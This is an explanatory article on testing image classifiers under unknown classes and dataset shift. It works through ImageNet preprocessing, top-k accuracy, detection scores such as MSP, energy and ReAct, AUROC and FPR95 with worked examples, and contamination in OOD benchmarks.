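# Testing image classifiers under unknown classes, covariate shift, domain shift and cropping, and why AUROC and top-k accuracy can disagree

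## What an image classifier outputs and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it from a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train a network by running a large set of labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They then test it on pictures not used in training. Researchers call the test pictures in-distribution (ID) if they show the same classes as the training pictures and come from the same process.

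This condition often fails in use. The object may belong to none of the listed classes, which makes the picture an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, though some authors use that term for any unfamiliar picture. Or the object may belong to a known class, but the picture is blurred, drawn, taken with a different camera, or cropped so tightly that little of the object remains. Researchers test classifiers on all these changes and mostly report two measures. Top-k accuracy measures how well the classifier names the object's class. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score assigned to each picture separates the pictures to accept from the pictures to flag. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

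Researchers usually test image classifiers on the 1,000-class part of ImageNet used in an annual competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe collecting candidate pictures from search engines and paying online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended class. Since 2012 the set has held 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. They kept the test labels secret, so researchers commonly report results on the validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

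### One photograph, from file to ranked list

PyTorch's *ResNet* page, part of the documentation for a widely used neural network programming library, provides a photograph of a dog and the code that classifies it.

The code first resizes the photograph so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, keeping the proportions. It then cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels out of the middle. For a photograph in the common 4:3 format, a little over half of the area remains. The procedure also changes how large the object looks compared with the training crops, which matters for zoomed images. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) analyses this effect. The code then scales each pixel's red, green and blue values to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The network receives a block of 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, 150,528 in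 all.

The network in the example is ResNet-18, which has 18 layers. Out of its last layer come 1,000 numbers, one per class, called logits. A logit can be negative or positive and has no unit; a higher one means only that the network favours that class more. To turn the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities, the code applies the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

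Each $p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. CMKL University's *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, a tutorial that runs this example, prints the five highest values: Samoyed 0.885, Arctic fox 0.046, white wolf 0.044, Pomeranian 0.006 and Great Pyrenees 0.005. The other 995 classes account for the remaining 0.015.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. Samoyed is about 19 times as probable as Arctic fox because its logit is about 3 higher, and raising its logit by 1 more would multiply that ratio by 2.7. Small changes in the logits can therefore change the probabilities a lot. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the 1,000 known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A photograph of an object that ImageNet does not cover still gets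 a ranked list of known classes, such as dogs, foxes and teapots.

Resizing to 256 and cropping to 224 is so common that *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) calls it "standard single-crop testing preprocessing", but it is not universal. PyTorch's *resnet50* page offers two sets of weights for the same 50-layer network. The older set classifies 76.13% of the validation images correctly after a resize to 256. The newer set classifies 80.858% correctly after a resize to 232, which leaves more of the picture inside the crop. The newer weights also come from a better training recipe, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of resizing, but running them with the old preprocessing does not reproduce PyTorch's test. By contrast, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses the same preprocessing for every model, for fairness, except on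 corrupted test images that arrive already cropped. Some earlier studies resized and cropped those images a second time, which loses detail and makes the comparison with clean images uneven.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-k accuracy is the share of labelled images whose true class is among the model's k highest-scoring classes. For top-1 accuracy, the highest-scoring class must be the true one. If the dog's label is Samoyed, the photograph counts as correct under both top-1 and top-5. If the label were Great Pyrenees, it would count as wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5, even though the network gave that class a probability of only half a percent. Top-k accuracy depends only on the order of the classes within each image, so one can compute it from the raw logits without applying the softmax.

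Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five answers because each image carries only one label, even if it shows several objects. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the picture indicates which of the two the annotators had in mind. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a third measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competition entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. Later work reports both top-1 and top-5. PyTorch lists error rates equivalent to 69.76% top-1 and 89.08% top-5 accuracy for ResNet-18, and 78.31% and 94.06% for the 152-layer version.

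Top-k accuracy needs to be compared with chance. A random guess of k different classes out of C includes the correct one with probability k/C. Chance is therefore 0.1% for top-1 and 0.5% for top-5 with 1,000 classes, and 0.5% and 2.5% with 200 classes.

Several benchmarks cover only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting unknown classes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on 200 classes and measured 86.37% top-1 accuracy, about 17 points above PyTorch's ResNet-18 on 1,000. Much of that difference must come from having fewer wrong classes to choose from. Some tests instead give a 1,000-class network images from only 200 of its classes. Chance accuracy is still 0.1% if the tester keeps all 1,000 logits, but deleting the 800 irrelevant ones raises it to 0.5% and tends to raise the network's accuracy too. Studies that don't report which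 logits were kept are hard to compare.

### Detection scores and thresholds

Measuring accuracy requires labels, which aren't available when the classifier is in use, so deciding which answers to distrust requires a detection score. This is a single number for each image, used to decide whether to accept the image or flag it. Images that score above a threshold are accepted, and the rest go to a human or get no answer.

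Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score there is, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It is the highest class probability the model gives an image:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The dog photograph has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.885, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts it and a threshold of 0.9 flags it. The predicted label is Samoyed either way. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes MSP, five years after its introduction, as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat.

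Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading an MSP such as 0.885 as an 88.5% chance of being right. When they fed pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the images that their network got wrong had an average MSP of 80%. But the images it got right tended to score higher still, so a detector can use the order of the scores even when their absolute level is misleading.

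### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC measures how well a detection score separates images that should be accepted from images that should be flagged. It is the probability that the score ranks a random image from the first group above a random image from the second, with ties counting one half. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of correct decisions at a fixed threshold, AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on the proportion of images that should be accepted. For example, if 99 images in 100 should be accepted, a detector that accepts everything has an accuracy of 99% even though it can't identify any image that should be flagged.

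We can calculate AUROC by hand for a small set of images. Suppose three images should be accepted, with MSPs of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, and two should be flagged, with MSPs of 0.60 and 0.30. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one image to accept and one to flag.

| Image to accept | against 0.60 | against 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | right order | right order |
| 0.70 | right order | right order |
| 0.45 | wrong order | right order |

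Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83.3%. If the third image had scored 0.60 instead of 0.45, it would tie with the first flagged image, which counts as half, and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 91.7%. Ordering every pair correctly gives 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. Halving all five scores would not change the AUROC, because their order would stay the same.

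AUROC is named after a second way to compute the same number, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of good images accepted against the share of bad images accepted as the threshold is lowered. In the example, two of the three good images are accepted first, followed by the bad image at 0.60, the last good image and the last bad one. The area under the curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, again 5/6.

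A working detector must use a single threshold. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of bad images (those that should be flagged) that are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of good images (those that should be accepted). Lower is better, and a random score gives 95%. With only three good images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all three. The threshold must then be just below 0.45, so the bad image at 0.60 is also accepted and the FPR95 is 50%.

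A classifier can have a high AUROC and still have a high FPR95. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) measured MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped pictures from other classes as the images to flag. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%. For another network, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with random noise as the images to flag, the AUROC was 84.3% and the FPR95 was 99.2%, worse than the 95% a random score would give. The noise usually scored below the real photographs, but almost none of it scored as low as the least certain 5% of them.

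Papers differ on which group they call "positive". Liang and colleagues use the term for ID images, as does the definition above. Zhang and colleagues use it for OOD images, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of OOD images. In the five-image example, flagging both OOD images means also flagging the ID image at 0.45, so the rate is 33% instead of 50%, even though the scores are the same. Converting one rate to the other requires the full ROC curve. AUROC is the same under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of every score leaves it unchanged.

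Hendrycks and Gimpel also note a weakness of AUROC, which is that it does not depend on how common each group is. At its 95% threshold, the CIFAR-10 detector above flags 5% of good images and 65.3% of bad ones. If one image in a hundred were bad, it would flag about 65 bad images and 495 good ones out of 10,000, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. They therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on these proportions.

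### Two questions and the images each one needs

A test can check whether the model still gives the right label or whether the detection score signals that something is wrong. These checks require different data.

Accuracy is meaningful only for images with a valid label, that is, images whose true class is on the model's list. A blurred photograph of a Samoyed still has a valid label because Samoyed is one of the 1,000 classes. When a photograph shows an animal outside those classes, every answer the model can give is wrong, so top-k accuracy is either undefined or always zero.

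Computing AUROC requires one group of images to accept and one to flag, but not the class of each image. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about OOD detection in the wide sense, where the images to flag may come from a new class, a corruption or another domain. In each case, the benchmark is a two-way sorting task. Someone must still check that each group contains only the images it should. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from one of the OOD datasets in their CIFAR-10 benchmark because they overlapped with CIFAR.

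An AUROC is almost meaningless unless the reader knows which images are in the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the same MSP in two ways on CIFAR-10. In the first test, the images to flag were the test images that the network had misclassified, and the AUROC was 93%. This task is now known as failure detection, and it requires class labels to determine which answers were wrong. In the second test, the images to flag were photographs of scenes from outside the ten classes, and the AUROC was 95%.

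Zhang and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 76.18% for a ResNet-50 on the full 1,000 classes. With MSP as the score, the AUROC is 76.02% against unknown classes that are hard to tell from the known ones, and 85.23% against easier ones. The accuracy and the first AUROC are close only by coincidence, since chance level is 0.1% for accuracy and 50% for AUROC. An AUROC of 76% means that when an image of a known class is paired with one of an unknown class, the unknown one gets the higher score in about one pair out of four.

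## How covariate, domain, crop and new-class shifts are told apart

Deciding which test images to accept and which to flag requires a rule for telling kinds of unfamiliar image apart. The usual rule starts from the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of an image x occurring with a label y. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommend the term "dataset shift" for any difference in this distribution between training and testing, having found six other names for it in earlier work.

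The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

P(x) describes how often each image turns up. P(y|x) gives the probability of each label once the image is known. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable):

$$P_{\text{test}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

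Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with a single number in place of an image. In training, the number comes from one of two bell curves, centred at −2 and 2 with a variance of 0.5, and it belongs to class 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$. In testing, the centres move to −1 and 1. An input of 0.2 has a 73% probability of belonging to class 1 before and after the move, because the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. But inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, where the classes are hardest to tell apart, grow from about 0.5% of the total to about 8%, so even the best possible classifier would make more mistakes.

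New-class shift changes the list of labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define it as a case where the training labels and the test labels have nothing in common:

$$Y_{\text{train}} \cap Y_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

This describes a test set that contains only new classes, which is how benchmarks usually supply them. A camera in use would capture a mix of known and new classes.

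A change that improves detection of new classes can reduce accuracy under covariate shift. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about an extra set of images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way became better at detecting most sets of new classes but worse at classifying covariate-shifted images of known ones.

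### Corruption, domain and crop shift

Nobody can check the condition on P(y|x) literally for real images. A pencil sketch of a dog never appears in a training set of photographs, so P_train(x) is zero and P_train(y|x) is undefined. Researchers rely on human judgement instead. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) classifies an image as covariate shift if it still fits one of the training categories, and as new-class shift if it fits none.

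By that test, corruption, domain and crop shift are all forms of covariate shift. Corruption shift degrades the image with noise, blur or heavy compression. Domain shift changes the image's source or style, and Jaeger and colleagues give the examples of medical images from different scanners and satellite images from different seasons. Crop shift changes how much of the scene the image shows, or how large the object appears. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the correct label stayed the same and a ResNet-50 still predicted it, but several detection scores fell.

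Jaeger and colleagues add subpopulation shift, in which a known class appears in a variety absent from training, such as an unseen breed of animal. They warn that WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts, uses the same term for a change in how common the categories are. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in class frequencies "prior probability shift".

### Where authors use the words differently

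Many papers call new-class shift "semantic shift", but they don't all define it the same way. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write C for the class and X for the image, and define semantic shift as

$$P_{\text{test}}(C \mid X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(X) = P_{\text{train}}(X)$$

Adding photographs of new classes normally changes P(X), the distribution of images. If 10% of the test images show cats and none of the training images do, the probability of drawing a cat photograph rises from zero in training to 10% in testing. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise note that a shift in P(Y), the distribution of labels, shifts P(X). P(X) could stay the same if the training set already contained the cats under another label, such as pictures of cats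 on sofas labelled "sofa".

The formula instead describes a change in how the same pictures are labelled, as when a museum reclassifies its photographs under a new scheme. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift. Wang and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the usual meaning than their formula is. Its new classes come from a larger version of ImageNet, so the objects change while the style of photography stays much the same. Their definition makes sense if "P(X) fixed" means only that the style is fixed.

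"Covariate shift" has also been defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(y|x) to stay the same, but one definition they collected requires it to change. They also restrict the term to problems in which the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a payment fraudulent. This excludes medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. It seems to exclude photographs too, because a photograph's appearance depends on the object in front of the camera, but researchers who work on images still use the term.

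*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) instead splits each image into a low-frequency part, which holds the broad areas of light and colour, and a high-frequency part, which holds edges and fine texture. In a semantic shift, the low-frequency part changes while the fine detail that goes with it stays about the same. Covariate shift is the reverse, with the fine detail changing and the low-frequency part staying about the same. A tight crop of a dog rearranges the large shapes in the picture, so it could count as a semantic shift under this definition even though it still shows a dog.

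*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) is one of the papers that use "OOD" in the wide sense, with "covariate-shifted OOD" alongside "semantic OOD".

### A cat, a beagle and a meerkat

Suppose a classifier is trained on only two classes, dog and vehicle, and is then given an image of a cat. Judged by the labels, the cat belongs to a new class, and neither answer is right. But a network can separate dogs from vehicles by learning what separates animals from vehicles, and then the cat is an unfamiliar example of an animal. Yang and colleagues, who give this example, call this case a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

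Yang and colleagues wanted no such cases in ImageNet-OOD, their collection of new-class images. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. They used the tree to widen each known class to a broad category that still kept it apart from other known classes, and used these categories to choose the new classes. In the two-class example, "dog" would widen to "animal", so the cat would drop out of the test.

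Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, work out when a detector could notice such a class at all. They describe each known class by the average $\mu_i$ of its feature vectors, which are lists of numbers summarising the images. The differences between these averages span what they call the semantic space:

$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

The remaining directions form the covariate space. The proof assumes that each class forms a round cloud around its average and that the classifier is linear, along with some milder conditions on training. Under these assumptions, differences in the covariate space do not affect the trained classifier's output. If a new class differs from a known class only in that space, both produce the same distribution of outputs, so no detection score computed from the outputs can separate them. When the two known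 classes are dog and vehicle, the semantic space is a single line in the direction from dog to vehicle, and cats may well fall at the same place along it as dogs.

Real networks are not linear, so Long and colleagues also ran an experiment on ImageNet's dogs. They trained one ResNet-18 on 100 kinds of dog as 100 separate classes. They trained another with the same dogs merged into a single "dog" class, plus 99 classes of other things. They tested both networks on 26 kinds of dog that neither had seen. With MSP as the detection score, the AUROC for separating unseen dogs from familiar ones was 73.2% for the first network and 50.8%, close to chance, for the second. Nine other detection scores also gave AUROCs near 50% for the second network. When the unseen classes were objects other than dogs, the second network's AUROC with MSP was 82.4%.

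Long and colleagues conclude that defining new classes by name alone is ambiguous. In this case, however, the label list resolves the ambiguity. If beagles were among the unseen breeds, the second network could still correctly label them "dog", so an AUROC near 50% would not be a fault. The first network would have no correct label for a beagle, so beagles would be a new class for it. The same photograph can therefore fall under either kind of shift, depending on how the engineers labelled the training set.

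The cat is a harder case because neither "dog" nor "vehicle" is correct. It is still a new class, but the classifier may have learned nothing that would let a detector flag it.

Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it is shown apes of a breed absent from training, "ape" is still the correct label, so this is covariate shift. A meerkat has no correct label, and neither does a photograph of a house number. The meerkat is near-OOD because it is another animal and only the object in the foreground has changed. The house number is far-OOD because the whole setting has changed too. They find the word "near" misleading, since the unseen apes are nearer still and tests of OOD detectors leave them out. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag those apes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) favours accepting known classes under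 covariate shift, while Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, would flag whatever the deployed model gets wrong.

Papers also use the term "non-semantic" differently. Jaeger and colleagues call the house number a "non-semantic" new-class shift because the context changes as well as the object, while Wang and colleagues use the term for shifts that leave the class unchanged.

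Some classes have different names but look the same in photographs. A viola is a new class to a network trained on violins but not violas, yet Yang and colleagues point out that people can hardly tell them apart unless they see them side by side. They also found that many images from the class "basin" could equally carry the label "lakeside", one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts such an image as a known class has not clearly made a mistake.

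### When a crop removes the object

Standard preprocessing cuts off the edges of a photograph, so a small object there can disappear before the network receives the image. Zooming in further makes this more likely. If a picture labelled "Samoyed" now shows only snow, none of the training classes is correct any more. The picture is therefore not an example of covariate shift, but it doesn't show a new class of object either.

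If a crop removes the dog but the benchmark keeps the label "Samoyed", the network loses accuracy when it doesn't name the breed and may gain accuracy by guessing it from the snow. Neither result measures recognition, so testers should leave such images out of the accuracy test. They can still use them as images that the network should flag.

A crop that shows only a patch of white fur falls in between. The animal could be a Samoyed, a Great Pyrenees or an Arctic fox, so P(y|x) spreads over all three. As the tester crops the picture further, there is no exact point at which the label stops being valid.

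### Shift as a matter of degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the question "is this image out-of-distribution?" has the same form as the sorites paradox, because nobody can state exactly how different an image must be. In that paradox, taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but anyone who applies that rule often enough must call a single grain a heap. They cite benchmarks that treat "African bush elephant" as new when "African elephant" is a known class, or that count a picture of an athlete as new although the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is also a known class. They propose measuring how far each image has shifted instead of deciding whether it is in or out of distribution.

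One method measures semantic shift and covariate shift separately using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into feature vectors and gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The method trains a rotation of the text features on short texts that combine an object with a style or type of image. Training pushes changes of object into the first half of the rotated vector and changes of style into the second half. The same rotation then splits an image's features into a semantic half and a covariate half.

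For each test image x, the semantic distance is the distance to the nearest ImageNet image x′ in the semantic half:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x'} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}})$$

The covariate distance is measured the same way in the other half. Long and colleagues measure to the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They divide each distance into eight levels, which gives a grid of 64 cells, and sort 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet collection into those cells.

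The split is good but imperfect. CLIP's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 67.5% using only the semantic half of the features, compared with 70.1% using all of them. Using only the covariate half, accuracy was 7.3%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so the covariate half still contains some information about the class.

The images are unevenly spread over the grid. The cell with the greatest semantic distance and the least covariate distance holds 898 images, and the opposite corner holds none. New objects tend to appear in unusual-looking pictures, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark whether a detector is responding to the new object or to the unusual look. Long and colleagues therefore added computer-generated images, 5,000 in each cell, in styles such as stained glass and papercut.

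Long and colleagues tested detection scores for a ResNet-50 on one cell at a time. On the ImageNet images, the AUROC of MSP rose by about 5.6 points per level of semantic distance and fell by about 2 points per level of covariate distance, so an unusual style made new classes somewhat harder to detect. On the generated images, several scores instead rose with covariate distance. They suggest that extreme styles are so unfamiliar that the style itself can cause the detectors to flag an image.

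The grid shows how performance changes with distance, which a single average would hide, but it still relies on a line between images to accept and images to flag. To compute an AUROC for a cell, Long and colleagues count every image in it as one to flag and compare these images with ordinary ImageNet test images. In the cells with the least semantic distance, a low AUROC may just mean that many of the images fit a known class. The distances also depend on CLIP, so a different model could place the same image in a different cell. Even with a blurred boundary, there are clear cases on both sides. For example, an image of a house number clearly doesn't belong to an ape or bear class.

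### What can be measured under each shift

The table covers the clear cases and, for AUROC, names the groups of images to compare.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Does a correct label exist? | Top-k accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption shift | Image quality, such as noise or blur | Yes, while the object is recognisable | Yes | Yes: right against wrong answers, or these images against new classes |
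| Domain shift | Source or style, such as scanner or sketch | Yes | Yes | Yes: same comparisons as for corruption |
| Subpopulation shift | Variety of a known class, such as an unseen ape | Yes, the broader class | Yes | Yes: same comparisons as for corruption |
| Crop shift, object recognisable | Amount of scene shown, or object's size or position | Yes | Yes | Yes: same comparisons as for corruption |
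| Crop that removes the object | The labelled object is gone | No | No | Yes, with these as the images to flag |
| New-class shift, near-OOD | Object, such as a meerkat instead of an ape | No | No | Yes: known against new classes |
| New-class shift, far-OOD | Object and setting, such as a house number | No | No | Yes: known against new classes |

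## Inputs from classes the model was never taught

None of the labels a model can choose is correct for a photograph of a new class. Researchers therefore measure how well a detection score separates such photographs from those of known classes, instead of measuring top-k accuracy.

### The standard benchmark

Many papers follow the procedure in OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues. The tester takes a trained classifier, often PyTorch's ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and uses it without changing its weights. The tester records a detection score for each of 45,000 ImageNet validation images, then does the same for a set of images from new classes. Comparing the two lists of scores gives an AUROC and an FPR95. The tester repeats this with several OOD sets and averages the results within a near-OOD group and a far-OOD group. To avoid tuning a detector on its test images, the tester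 chooses its settings using the other 5,000 validation images and 1,763 images held out from one of the OOD sets.

The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the 1,000 standard classes. NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked the images individually for *In or Out?*. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures (patterns such as stripes) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from the Open Images collection). *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds an "extreme" group of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes).

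"Near" and "far" only have meaning relative to the training classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset with tasks such as Almond and Wheat, for which it counts ImageNet, iNaturalist and Textures as extreme. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace hand-made groups with distances between CLIP features. By their measure, a set of house-number photographs is at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets for CIFAR-10 by what the images show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect.

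### How detectors compute a score

Besides MSP, the common detection scores use the logits, the features from the network's second-to-last layer, or an edited version of those features.

The simplest logit scores are the maximum logit and the energy score:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another image 4, −4 and −5. The differences between the logits are the same, so both images have an MSP of 0.9995, but the energy score is about 10 for the first and about 4 for the second. Images from new classes tend to produce lower logits because they contain less of what the network uses to recognise its known classes, so the energy score can flag an image that MSP accepts. The logarithm of MSP equals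 the maximum logit minus the energy score.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's feature vector $\phi(x)$ is from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary around their class averages, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. A nearest-neighbour score (KNN) instead uses the distance to the features of the closest training images. It does not assume that each class forms a single cluster, but it requires storing training features.

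ReAct clips the features before the last layer turns them into logits:

$$\tilde a_j = \min(a_j, b)$$

Here $a_j$ is one feature, also called an activation, and $b$ is a high percentile of the activations on training images. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) explain in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that images of new classes often produce a few abnormally large activations, which make the network overconfident. If $b$ is 1, an activation of 9 with weight 1 adds 1 to the logit instead of 9. Activations on ordinary images rarely exceed $b$, so the logits for those images change little. The tester then computes the energy score from the new logits. A related method, ASH, removes the smaller activations and, in some versions, scales up the rest.

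### Results, and why far-OOD is usually easier

Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Detection score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Maximum logit | 76.46% | 89.57% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |

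ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD sets but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD sets. Changing the training helps more on near-OOD sets. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered images, raises the near-OOD AUROC to 82.16%.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average far-OOD FPR95s of 51.45% for MSP and 38.39% for energy with the same kind of network. Its AUROCs match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal, so its FPR95s probably also follow the reversed convention Zhang and colleagues use. If so, a detector using the energy score would flag 38% of ordinary ImageNet images to catch 95% of far-OOD ones.

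The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. Guglielmo and Masana averaged results over the near- and far-OOD sets and found that ASH-S, a version of ASH that scales the remaining activations, had an AUROC of 89.68% with a ResNet-50 but 22.68% with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. ReAct fell only from 87.15% to 79.12%. With the ViT, ASH-S usually ranked new-class images above known ones. It computes its scaling factor on the assumption that activations are never negative, which is true for a ResNet-50 but not for this transformer. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of about 77%, but an engineer with no OOD images would not know to do that.

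Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work showing that most of the Mahalanobis method's poor performance at ImageNet scale disappears when every feature vector is first rescaled to the same length. This version is called Mahalanobis++.

Far-OOD sets are easier for ImageNet classifiers partly by definition, since Zhang and colleagues put the easier sets in that group. They are also easier because their images, such as pictures of woven patterns, share fewer visual features with the known classes. A new class that resembles a known one shares many of its features, such as fur or wheels, so it tends to produce high logits and a feature vector close to a known class average. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by sorting new-class images into 100 groups by their distance from the closest ImageNet image, using features from a separately trained network. AUROC tended to rise with distance.

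Far-OOD sets are not always easier to detect than near-OOD sets. In the benchmark for CIFAR-100, which groups the sets by what the images show, MSP has an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD sets and 77.76% on far-OOD sets, which include handwritten digits and house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built synthetic "unit tests" from images that no person would mistake for a normal photograph, such as imitations of a camera failure. Many detectors performed poorly on them, particularly some that did well on natural images. An image can look nothing like the training data and still activate the features of a known class.

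### Known objects among the unknown

A benchmark for new classes is valid only if its OOD images contain no objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet, left out the unclear ones, and counted how many of the rest showed an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The share was 59.5% in Places, a set of scene photographs that many earlier papers used. It was 41.6% in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in iNaturalist.

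Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". Others come from individual photographs that also show something from a known class. A picture labelled "table knife" may include a plate, and a picture labelled "striped" in Textures may show a zebra.

These errors penalise better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, a known class, and gave it a high MSP, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and flagged the image as unknown, which the benchmark counted as correct. On Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs, removing the contaminated images lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis, so the errors had also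 made the two scores look closer than they were.

Contamination could lower AUROC even for a detector that makes no mistakes. Suppose a detector ranks images containing a known object just as it ranks ordinary ImageNet images, and ranks all other images below them. On SSB-hard, its AUROC would be only 0.584 + ½ × 0.416, or 79.2%.

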